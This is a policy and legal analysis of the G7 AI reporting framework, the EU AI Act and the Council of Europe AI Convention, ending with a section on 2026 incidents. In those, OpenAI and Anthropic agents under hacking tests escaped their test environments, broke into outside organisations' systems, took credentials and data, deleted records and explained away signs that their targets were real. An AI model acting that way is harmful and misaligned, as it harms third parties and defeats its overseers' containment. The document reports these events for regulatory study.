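On 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, the OECD launched a second version of the form after testing it with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is simpler for small firms, sorts questions by role and covers AI agents. It still follows the same eleven actions, so the G7 has so far changed the form but not the Code. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* reports that the Friends Group, a wider circle of governments that support the process, adopted an action plan for 2026 in Tokyo in March.

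The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* asks for more information about systems in use than its predecessor did. Question 2B asks how an organisation uses incident reports after release to update its risk assessments and trigger corrective action. Question 2A asks who has authority to approve a release, on what evidence, and with which safeguards in place. Another question asks developers and deployers of agents which controls they apply. The options include limits on the tools an agent may use, human approval for sensitive actions, and logs of the agent's actions. Organisations can also tick "not currently implemented".

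Question 1A partly fills the gap on thresholds by asking how an organisation defines the point at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable" unless reduced. Organisations with no formal threshold may describe their decision process instead. The G7 still sets no limit of its own, but readers can see which developers have set one.

The revision may have made the answers on monitoring less informative. Question 13 covers practices after release and includes a tick box for "Conduct post-deployment monitoring". A company can tick it whether it scans every conversation for signs of weapons research or has one employee read complaints once a week. Tick boxes make reports quicker to complete and easier to compare, but the comparison shows little unless companies add a description, which is optional for this question. The questions on incidents don't cover how many there were, how serious they were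 or how long the company took to respond.

### Who has reported, and who has not

The first round produced 25 reports, of which the OECD had published 19 by early May 2025. Amazon, which had pledged to take part, reported on 31 October, more than six months after the April deadline. In the second round, the OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more by 19 November. They include reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere, and Google seems to have reported again too.

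The growth has come mostly from organisations that do not build frontier models. Ten of the 35 reports in the second round are from France, which held the G7 presidency and had no participant in the first round. One of the ten is from RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Elsewhere in the round, reports come from a Korean preparatory school and several small consultancies. These reports may be useful to similar organisations, but the Code was meant for developers of "the most advanced" systems, and only a handful of those developers take part.

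Several leading developers have not published reports, including Meta and xAI, which develops the Grok models. Neither was among the companies that pledged to report in 2025 or 2026. Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, pledged in May 2026 to use the new form but had no report on the list by 19 November. No Chinese developer has reported either, and probably none could, since China does not appear to meet any of the conditions for taking part.

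Companies that are not on the list may still disclose information elsewhere. Meta, which is not on it, has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit group, found that the framework now gave more detail on how Meta identifies risks, and recommended that Meta set up a way of auditing it. However, a customer who wants to compare Meta with Google on incident response will not find their answers to the same questions in one place.

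More than 50 organisations promised in May 2026 to complete the new form, but only about 20 of them had a report on the OECD's list by 19 November. Of the 25 that reported in the first round, about 16 had reported again. By early December the other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without a new report, which is a ground for removal from the brand page. Some reports may still be awaiting publication, and Amazon has pledged to use the new form.

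### What the first reports contained

The OECD's analysis of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, appeared in September 2025 and covers 20 submissions. The total on the framework's page is 25, which includes five reports that arrived later. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarizes the analysis in ten findings, mostly using "many" or "most" rather than exact counts.

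Many of the 20 organisations said they used adversarial testing and AI-assisted tools to look for weaknesses. Those with highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Organisations also described releasing systems in stages, so a fault would reach few people at first. On incidents, the OECD found response plans, cooperation within the industry and more willingness to share lessons from failures. Content provenance was less advanced. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar techniques. These are self-reports, so they are better evidence of what organisations consider good practice than of what they do.

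Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and conducted interviews for *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an outside study by researchers mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Nine of the reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on specific models.

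That split limits what the reports can show about deployment. A company-wide description of monitoring might be accurate for a flagship chatbot and wrong for an older model the company still sells to software firms. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. In an appendix, Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's at 60, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28 and Anthropic's at 10. About a third of the submissions relied heavily on links to other documents.

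Bogen and colleagues found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations seldom separated current practices from planned ones and rarely gave measurements such as error rates. The researchers also found that companies under intense public scrutiny, which had the resources to answer in detail, sometimes gave less specific information than others and referred readers to their own documents. They partly blamed the form, because questions beginning "Does your organization" invite short answers. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also attributed the wide variation in answers partly to the unstructured form, and noted that organisations often mentioned EU legislation as an influence on their governance.

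### OpenAI and Anthropic on monitoring and incidents

Two reports from the first round show how much developers' answers can differ. OpenAI and Anthropic are close competitors with similar products, and their reports appeared within ten minutes of each other on 15 April 2025. The table compares their answers to five questions about what happens once a model is in use, taken from each company's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

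| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1(b) How do you identify incidents and misuse? | Automated classifiers, rules, content review, and manual and automated analysis | Refers to three sections of its website |
| 1(d) Do you use incident reports to identify risks? | Yes | Yes |
| 1(e) Who can report problems, and do you reward them? | Disclosure policy for security flaws, feedback form for odd behaviour, public bug bounty | Refers to its website |
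| 2(a) What steps do you take across the lifecycle? | Monitoring after release, new evaluations based on real use, real-time checks on agents | Refers to its website |
| 2(b) How does testing lead to action? | Findings from monitoring and reports "can be fed back" into models, classifiers or policies | Refers to its website |

OpenAI's report is the more useful one for someone reading only the OECD's site. It says the company tests a model before release, watches for unexpected behaviour and misuse during deployment, evaluates the model again with data from real use, and then updates its tests as new kinds of misuse appear. It also acknowledges that further training can change a system's behaviour, so old risk scores may need checking. For AI agents, it describes monitoring that tracks and enforces safe behaviour in real time.

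OpenAI's answers in the table leave out the details an outsider would most want: what share of use its classifiers examine, how often they miss something, and how many accounts the company has acted against. The word "can" in the answer to 2(b) describes a possibility. The most precise figures in that part of the report concern work before release. More than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

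Anthropic's report consists mostly of references to the company's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages on its safety practices. Thirty-six of the 39 answers refer readers there. This lets a company that has signed several overlapping sets of commitments keep one account up to date and avoid contradicting itself. The hub's section on monitoring after release is fairly specific. It describes a form for reporting security flaws, bug bounties, an email address for safety problems and three internal channels for employees, one of them anonymous.

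But the linked hub can change after a company files its report. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's hub includes a compliance framework published in December 2025 and a safety policy revised in February 2026, so a reader who follows a link from the April 2025 report finds commitments that did not exist when the company filed it. An earlier copy of the hub mentions "private" bug bounty programmes that covered vulnerabilities in Anthropic's models, whereas the July 2026 version drops the word "private" and mentions the company's classifier systems instead. These changes may well be improvements, but no one can follow them through the OECD's site.

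The other problem is that a link may not lead to an answer. Question 4(d) asked whether the organisation documents the steps it takes after an incident. Anthropic referred readers to its section on monitoring after release. At least in its July 2026 version, that section explains how people can report a problem but not how the company records its response. The OECD's check would not catch this, because the link works.

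The one concrete fact Anthropic gave about sharing incident information was that, as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, it had signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances. OpenAI wrote that it shares what it learns from attacks, such as phishing emails aimed at its staff, with other AI companies. The public cannot tell from either statement what the companies exchange. *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a Future of Life Institute review from November, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at either company and considered the details of the Forum's agreement unclear.

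Anthropic does publish some figures elsewhere. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. The bans show that people or software are monitoring use. But they cover breaches of any of the company's terms, including use from countries where it does not offer its service, so the total is a poor measure of how often people attempt something dangerous.

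### Does public reporting discipline companies?

Supporters of the framework believe that companies will improve their practices if they have to describe them in public. The most credible evidence comes from several participants who told the OECD that completing the form had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. This is plausible, since writing down how a company handles incidents may reveal that two departments each thought the other was responsible for them. But these organisations chose to take part, and a company with nothing in place could stay away.

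Reports may also influence customers' choices. Business at OECD, which represents employers' organisations at the OECD, argues that common reporting makes it easier to compare how companies reduce risk. A bank choosing a model supplier could read both suppliers' answers on incidents and write the better one into its contract, making a voluntary statement legally binding. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large buyers could count good reports in a supplier's favour. For now, comparison is hard and relatively few people are trying. About half of the people Bogen and colleagues surveyed had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

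According to the OECD, participants "strongly object" to any ranking of reports because it might penalize honesty and discourage others from joining. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admitted to forty incidents would look worse than one that admitted to none, even though the first might only have better monitoring. But public reporting could put pressure on companies mainly through competition over reputation, and without comparisons they have little to compete over. Ranking companies on how fully they answer, rather than on how many problems they admit to, would meet most of the objection.

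Critics are right that the reports are unchecked self-description, as the OECD acknowledges in its own disclaimer. The reports are still adequate for learning which methods companies use, since few would invent a bug bounty programme that anyone can look up. They are much weaker evidence of whether monitoring works, because only the company has the data and it could lose business by giving an unflattering answer.

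In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cybersecurity incidents that involved its models. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, then asked the company how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, the closed software environment meant to confine it. Casar (2026) wrote on 2 September that Anthropic had not addressed this question in its reply or released the logs he had requested. Neither version of the OECD's form asks for this number, so a company could complete the form in full without disclosing it. The OECD's separate public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the same events, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), but participants do not have to explain such entries in their reports.

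Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who did it, when, and with what result. They also suggest including more measurements and writing out answers in the form. The 2026 revision adopted their idea of separate questions for different roles, but the OECD still does not verify what organisations submit. An audit would take far more work than the few hours the OECD estimated for the first form, and small firms might drop out. The OECD could avoid this by asking for audits only from developers of the most capable models, since they can afford them and the G7 originally wrote the Code for them.

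## How the European Union applies the convention to companies

The G7 Code relies on companies' unchecked descriptions of their own conduct. The same companies have legal duties in the European Union under the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The EU now also uses the Act to carry out the Council of Europe's Convention. The Convention is vague about what a company must do once people are using its system, so the Act supplies most of the detail, including how many days a company has to report a death.

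### The declaration of 15 May 2026

When the EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, Moldova, it chose the fuller option for private companies, as Norway had. Under its declaration, which is in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU by implementing the AI Act. Other EU laws may contribute. (The Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states vote on EU law, is separate from the Council of Europe.)

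The declaration covers release and use but not development, which the Convention's commentary treats as part of the lifecycle. This omission matters less because many of the AI Act's design duties apply when a system is sold. A company that sells a high-risk recruitment tool, for example, must have trained it on data that meets the Act's quality criteria, so a regulator can examine the training once the tool is on the market. The declaration gives other Parties no such assurance about a system that a company develops but never releases or uses in the EU.

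The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) contained an earlier draft of the declaration, which had "putting into service" where the final text has "making available". In the AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, whereas making it available means supplying it to others in the course of business. A bank that builds a credit-scoring tool for its own staff therefore puts it into service but does not make it available. The word "using" probably still covers the bank, but the declaration no longer contains the one term that expressly includes such cases.

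### Why the EU ratified in place of its member states

Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the EU exclusive power to conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The Commission argued in its June 2025 proposal, COM(2025) 265, that the Convention was such an agreement. The AI Act already fully harmonises the rules on selling and using AI systems. According to the Commission, the Convention covers the same public and private actors, has similar exemptions for research, defence and national security, and imposes duties that largely overlap with the Act's. If France and Germany had joined separately, each could have made commitments on matters that the AI Act settles for both.

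The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. On 21 April the Council accepted the Commission's reasoning and decided that "only the Union should become a party", which is why there is a single ratification for the 27 countries.

The member states wanted to keep their influence even though they would not have their own seats. The EU will therefore ask for 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will monitor the Convention and recommend how to interpret it. If the Convention entered into force with the minimum of five Parties, including the EU, and the other four had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. The Parties must adopt the rules of procedure by consensus, so any of them could block this.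 In that case, the Commission should propose allowing the member states to join alongside the EU.

The Council also instructed the Commission not to discuss national security in the Conference. Its decision describes national security activities as excluded from the Convention, although Article 3(2) only permits a Party to exclude them. The EU has thus taken the widest exemption available, mainly because its treaties reserve national security to the member states.

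### Duties after the sale of a high-risk system

The AI Act's most detailed rules on deployment concern high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement.

Article 16 of the Convention does not specify what a recruitment firm in Spain must do when it buys a tool to rank job applicants, but the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the corresponding duties for deployers. The firm must follow the provider's instructions for the tool and monitor how it operates. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", which closely matches the advice in the Convention's commentary. As far as it controls the data it enters, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep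 the tool's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using AI to help decide about them.

If the firm has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must also suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. This duty is much stricter than Article 16(3) of the Convention, which only requires a Party to "seek to ensure" an adequate response to harm.

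Article 72 requires the provider to keep monitoring the tool after selling it, using a system based on a written plan. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the Commission's power to prescribe a common template for this plan. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the change gives providers more flexibility, and the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Without a mandatory template, plans may be harder to compare, which was also a weakness of the G7 reports.

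Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incidents happened. The general limit is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first and fill in the rest later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures.

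Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a tool that systematically rejected applicants from one ethnic group could trigger a report even if nobody suffered physical harm. But the pattern may go unnoticed and unreported, because a rejected applicant sees only her own result and the firm may never compare results across groups unless the provider's instructions tell it to.

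### Dates after the 2026 amendments

Most of the duties on the Spanish firm do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the EU postponed them. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The table lists the new dates and those that have not changed, most of which are in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

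| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Notices to chatbot users, and labels for deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
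| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The EU did not postpone the chapter that contains the articles on monitoring plans and incident reports. However, these articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a recruitment tool as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so reports on such tools will probably start then.

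Because of the delay, if the Convention entered into force on 1 April 2027, the EU would be bound by it for eight months before the EU's main rules on recruiters and lenders applied. Data protection law would cover part of this gap, since it restricts fully automated decisions.

A second gap could last longer. Under the amended Article 111, except for systems intended for public authorities, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Sellers can also keep selling copies of the same type and model. The Spanish firm could therefore buy a tool in 2027 and use it for years without having to meet the duties in Article 26. This fits poorly with Article 16 of the Convention, which requires repeated risk assessments and has no exception for older systems.

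### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market. These risks may involve public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

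The AI Act identifies models with systemic risk mainly by their training compute. According to the European Commission (2025), it presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. Training compute is easy to count and available early, but it is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. The Commission may therefore designate other models, and a provider above the threshold may contest the presumption. *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider must show from the model's capabilities that it does not present a systemic risk.

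Providers of these models have four extra duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". They must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

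The duty to assess risks in Article 55 of the Act expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The Act is broader on this point than the EU's declaration under the Convention. A later EU law could therefore remove the word "development" from Article 55 without contradicting anything the EU had declared to the other Parties.

### The EU code of practice, step by step

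Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or what counts as undue delay. Independent experts filled in these details in a voluntary code of practice, which the AI Office published on 10 July 2025. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the measures for models with systemic risk.

Starting before release, a company that signs must examine four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it normally defines tiers based on measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must be beyond what the model can currently do. For example, one cyberattack tier might cover models that can exploit known software flaws, and the next might cover models that can break into a well-defended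 network without help. The company decides in advance which safeguards each tier requires and when the remaining risk would be unacceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the company should not release the model, and it may have to restrict or withdraw one already on sale.

The companies set these tiers themselves, so a developer could place the dangerous tier well above its next model's expected abilities. The main check is that the developer must explain its choices to the AI Office, which can compare them with its competitors' choices.

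Before placing the model on the market, the company gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report covers the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced its systemic risks. The company also sets a "Security Goal", which determines the protection it needs against hackers and insiders, including for the parameters of models it has not released.

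Once the model is in use, the company collects evidence on whether its earlier conclusions still hold. It can draw on user feedback, incident reports, prizes for finding flaws, and studies of how people use the model. It should also normally give independent evaluators free access to the model to look for problems the company has missed.

The company must update the Model Report when it has reason to believe that something, such as a new ability, a new tool or a serious incident, has materially undermined its case for release. If the company causes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. For example, a developer that wanted to give a released chatbot access to the web and email would have to consider whether the new tools undermined its case for release and, if so, update the report before switching them on. The G7 Code might let it add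 those tools without a new test. For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

When a serious incident occurs, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
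- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved and keep the records for at least five years.

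The deadlines are precise, but the events that trigger them are less clearly defined. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* points out that the Commission's draft guidance on incidents dealt only with high-risk systems, so it did not settle the criteria. If an AI agent enters another company's network, reads a few files and leaves, its developer could argue that the breach was not "serious". A developer that interprets the word narrowly will report fewer incidents than its competitors and may look safer.

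CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". This seems right for the duties to update reports and meet deadlines. But the EU code's legal force is limited. Under Article 55, providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European standard is available, while those that don't sign must use other adequate means to show that they comply. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the 2026 amendments adds that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity. A company that signs and follows the code is therefore in a better position with the regulator but is not immune from enforcement. Meta, which declined to sign in July 2025, still has to meet Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it sells in the EU.

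### The Commission's powers and fines

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and request corrective measures, including restricting or withdrawing the model. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or fails to cooperate, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. When setting the fine, the Commission must take account of commitments a company has made in a code of practice, which gives companies a modest reason to sign one.

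The 2026 amendments also expanded the AI Office's powers over finished systems. It now supervises most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended articles. A developer's own chatbot therefore comes under the AI Office, while a bank's customer service tool built on the same model comes under national authorities. The AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU, order a company to preserve its records, and turn promises a company offers during an investigation into legally binding commitments. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or roughly €7 million a day for the €50 billion company.

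These powers give the EU's way of applying the Convention more force than the treaty has alone. The Commission could directly fine a provider that ignored a dangerous fault. The Conference of the Parties cannot fine anyone, so the Convention could at most lead to a discussion of whether the EU had done enough.

### Whether the treaty adds anything to EU law

Ratification gave companies in the EU no new duties. In effect, the EU promised other states that it would follow its own law. The Council's decision requires the EU to implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law, and the Commission considers the treaty's principles and obligations already covered by the Act. Szczepanski (2026), in *Council of Europe AI Convention*, reports that two parliamentary committees recommended joining because the treaty was compatible with the Act and left the EU's regulatory system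 intact.

This view relies on the two texts matching, but they match only "to a large extent", in the Council's words. The Convention covers any AI activity that could interfere with human rights, whereas the AI Act's monitoring and incident rules apply mainly to high-risk systems and the most capable models. A companion chatbot for teenagers is not on the Act's high-risk list as such. Its developer must tell users they are talking to a machine and avoid banned forms of manipulation, and data protection and product liability laws also apply. But if the developer builds on another company's model, the Act may not require it to monitor for harm or report a death. A Party that took Article 16 seriously would probably need to fill that gap, so the Convention may require more of the EU than the EU has acknowledged.

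Supporters of ratification can also argue that it would make it harder for the EU to weaken its rules later. International agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states, and they rank above ordinary EU legislation. If the EU repealed the monitoring duties on deployers, it would need some other way to meet Article 16 once the Convention was in force. However, the EU's Court of Justice normally overturns legislation for conflicting with a treaty only when the treaty's terms are unconditional and sufficiently precise, and few of the Convention's duties are. The EU could also amend its declaration at any time and choose "other appropriate measures" for companies instead.

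The 2026 amendments are an early sign that the treaty does little to restrain lawmakers. On 8 July, less than two months after ratification, the EU softened the duty to train staff in the use of AI. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they need only take measures to support its development. The Convention would probably not have prevented this even if it had been in force, because its article on digital literacy only obliges Parties to "encourage and promote" it. The EU might have found it harder to defend postponing the high-risk rules, because this left a duty without most of its content for 16 months. But it could have pointed to data protection law and to the two years it has before its first report.

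The protection against weakening is therefore mostly political. The EU will have to describe its measures to other governments regularly, and a repeal would be harder to explain than a delay. How much pressure this creates will depend partly on whether the EU gets the 27 votes it wants.

Supporters also claim that the EU's method could serve as a model for other states. The Commission presents the Convention as a way to promote trustworthy AI beyond the EU. A government that wants to apply the treaty to companies could copy the AI Act's deployer duties or incident deadlines without adopting the whole act. The EU's declaration is more useful for this purpose than Norway's because it points to rules that another government can adapt.

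Evidence for this effect will be hard to interpret. Seven of the other 20 signatories, including Ukraine and Bosnia and Herzegovina, are candidates for EU membership and must align their laws with the EU's anyway. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt much EU market law through the European Economic Area. If any of these ten countries copied the AI Act, the treaty would probably not be the main reason. Canada, Japan or Uruguay would be a better test if they ratify.

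## Testing and internal use before release: the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. This is the first case to test the Commission's new powers over model providers. The developers were still testing the models, and one was a prototype that its developer never meant to release. Whether deployment rules apply to such a case depends on how each text separates testing from release.

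### What the companies disclosed

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, and the other was the prototype. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the prototype drove most of the attack, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The agents obtained "limited private data" and credentials for several of the platform's systems. An OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, more than six weeks earlier.

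The announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found among 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environment, built by a partner company, was online by mistake. In the most serious case, the model reached a live database. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, after searching about 481 million transcripts (records of what models wrote and did) and finding no others as severe. All four happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before a release. Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to an operational failure, but by September it had concluded that the models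 had also acted recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real.

The third set of incidents happened outside the companies. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions (Cai, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*). Some of the agents had targeted real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions in ten of its 122 runs. In this case the testers had deliberately given the Anthropic model internet access.

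### How the European Commission responded

By 31 July the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In early September a Commission spokesman confirmed that it had received an incident report on another case, in which OpenAI agents had taken over a German website, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss loss of control. The same day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

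Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the AI Office asks whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

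According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

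### Whether the systems were "made available for use"

In a country bound by the Convention, the research exemption in Article 3(3) could cover the same tests only if the system was "not yet made available for use".

GPT-5.6 Sol is the easiest case to bring under the Convention because customers could already use it. A government could reply that the Convention applies to systems rather than models, and that the tested system was a different one because it combined the same model with other tools and weaker safeguards, and no customer could obtain it. The commentary gives this reply some support, since it accepts that the lifecycle may start again after a substantial change. But on this view a developer could make any product exempt again by turning off its safeguards, so the most dangerous version of a product would be the least regulated. A government that wanted the treaty to have any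 effect here would have to reject that result.

The prototype is much harder to bring under the Convention. Only OpenAI's staff had access to it, and they used it for research. One argument against the exemption is that the words "not yet" suggest a system on its way to release. Once such a system is released, the Convention also covers its design, but the exemption would keep a prototype that is never released outside the treaty permanently. This argument probably reads too much into the words. Most research leads to no product, and the drafters can hardly have meant to exempt successful experiments while regulating failed ones.

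In the UK tests, someone outside the company was using the models. This access is better read as testing than as making the models "available for use", since the commentary lists testing and supply as separate activities. If any outside access made a system "available for use", a developer that invited independent testers would lose the exemption, while one that kept its model to itself would not. Because the institute is a public authority, the UK would, if it ratified, have to apply the whole Convention to any of the institute's own activities that the exemption did not cover, without the choice of methods that it would have for companies. It could try to rely on the national security exemption, but it would have to show that the tests served national security interests.

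### Whether the tests could interfere with rights

The second half of Article 3(3) removes the exemption when someone carries out testing "in such a way" that it has the potential to interfere with rights. Actual interference is not required, although it probably occurred in one Anthropic test, where the model mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Article 11 of the Convention protects the privacy of the people whose data it downloaded.

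A developer could answer that it had planned a closed exercise against invented targets. On this view, the words "in such a way" refer to the design of the test, and the design put nobody at risk. Almost any experiment could harm someone if enough went wrong, so counting every accident would leave little of the exemption. Breaking into a company's server also does not in itself breach anyone's human rights, unless the server holds information about people or people depend on it.

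This answer would work for most software tests but is weak for these, because the developers had told the models to break into computers and had reduced the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Containment is the main protection for people outside a test like this, so its quality is part of how the test is carried out. Anthropic's environment was never sealed. OpenAI knew in late May that an agent had got past its controls. After a security incident in early July, it made repairs and resumed the tests before those in charge of the response understood the wider problem.

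The case for applying the Convention would be even stronger if a developer repeated such a test now, because since July 2026 it can no longer say that nobody had foreseen such an escape. The Party would then need measures under Article 16 that covered hacking tests, such as a duty to check the containment beforehand, monitor the runs and keep records. It would not have to ban the tests, which also protect people by revealing what a model can do before customers get it.

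### The AI Act's research exemption

The AI Act has a similar exemption in Article 2(8), which covers research, testing or development on AI systems or models before a provider places them on the market or puts them into service. It does not cover testing "in real world conditions" and, unlike the Convention's exemption, has no condition about the potential to interfere with rights. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

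Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies when an exempt system escapes. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the dispute, and *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent that escapes during development has been put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited the Hugging Face incident, which affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read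 as leaving a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

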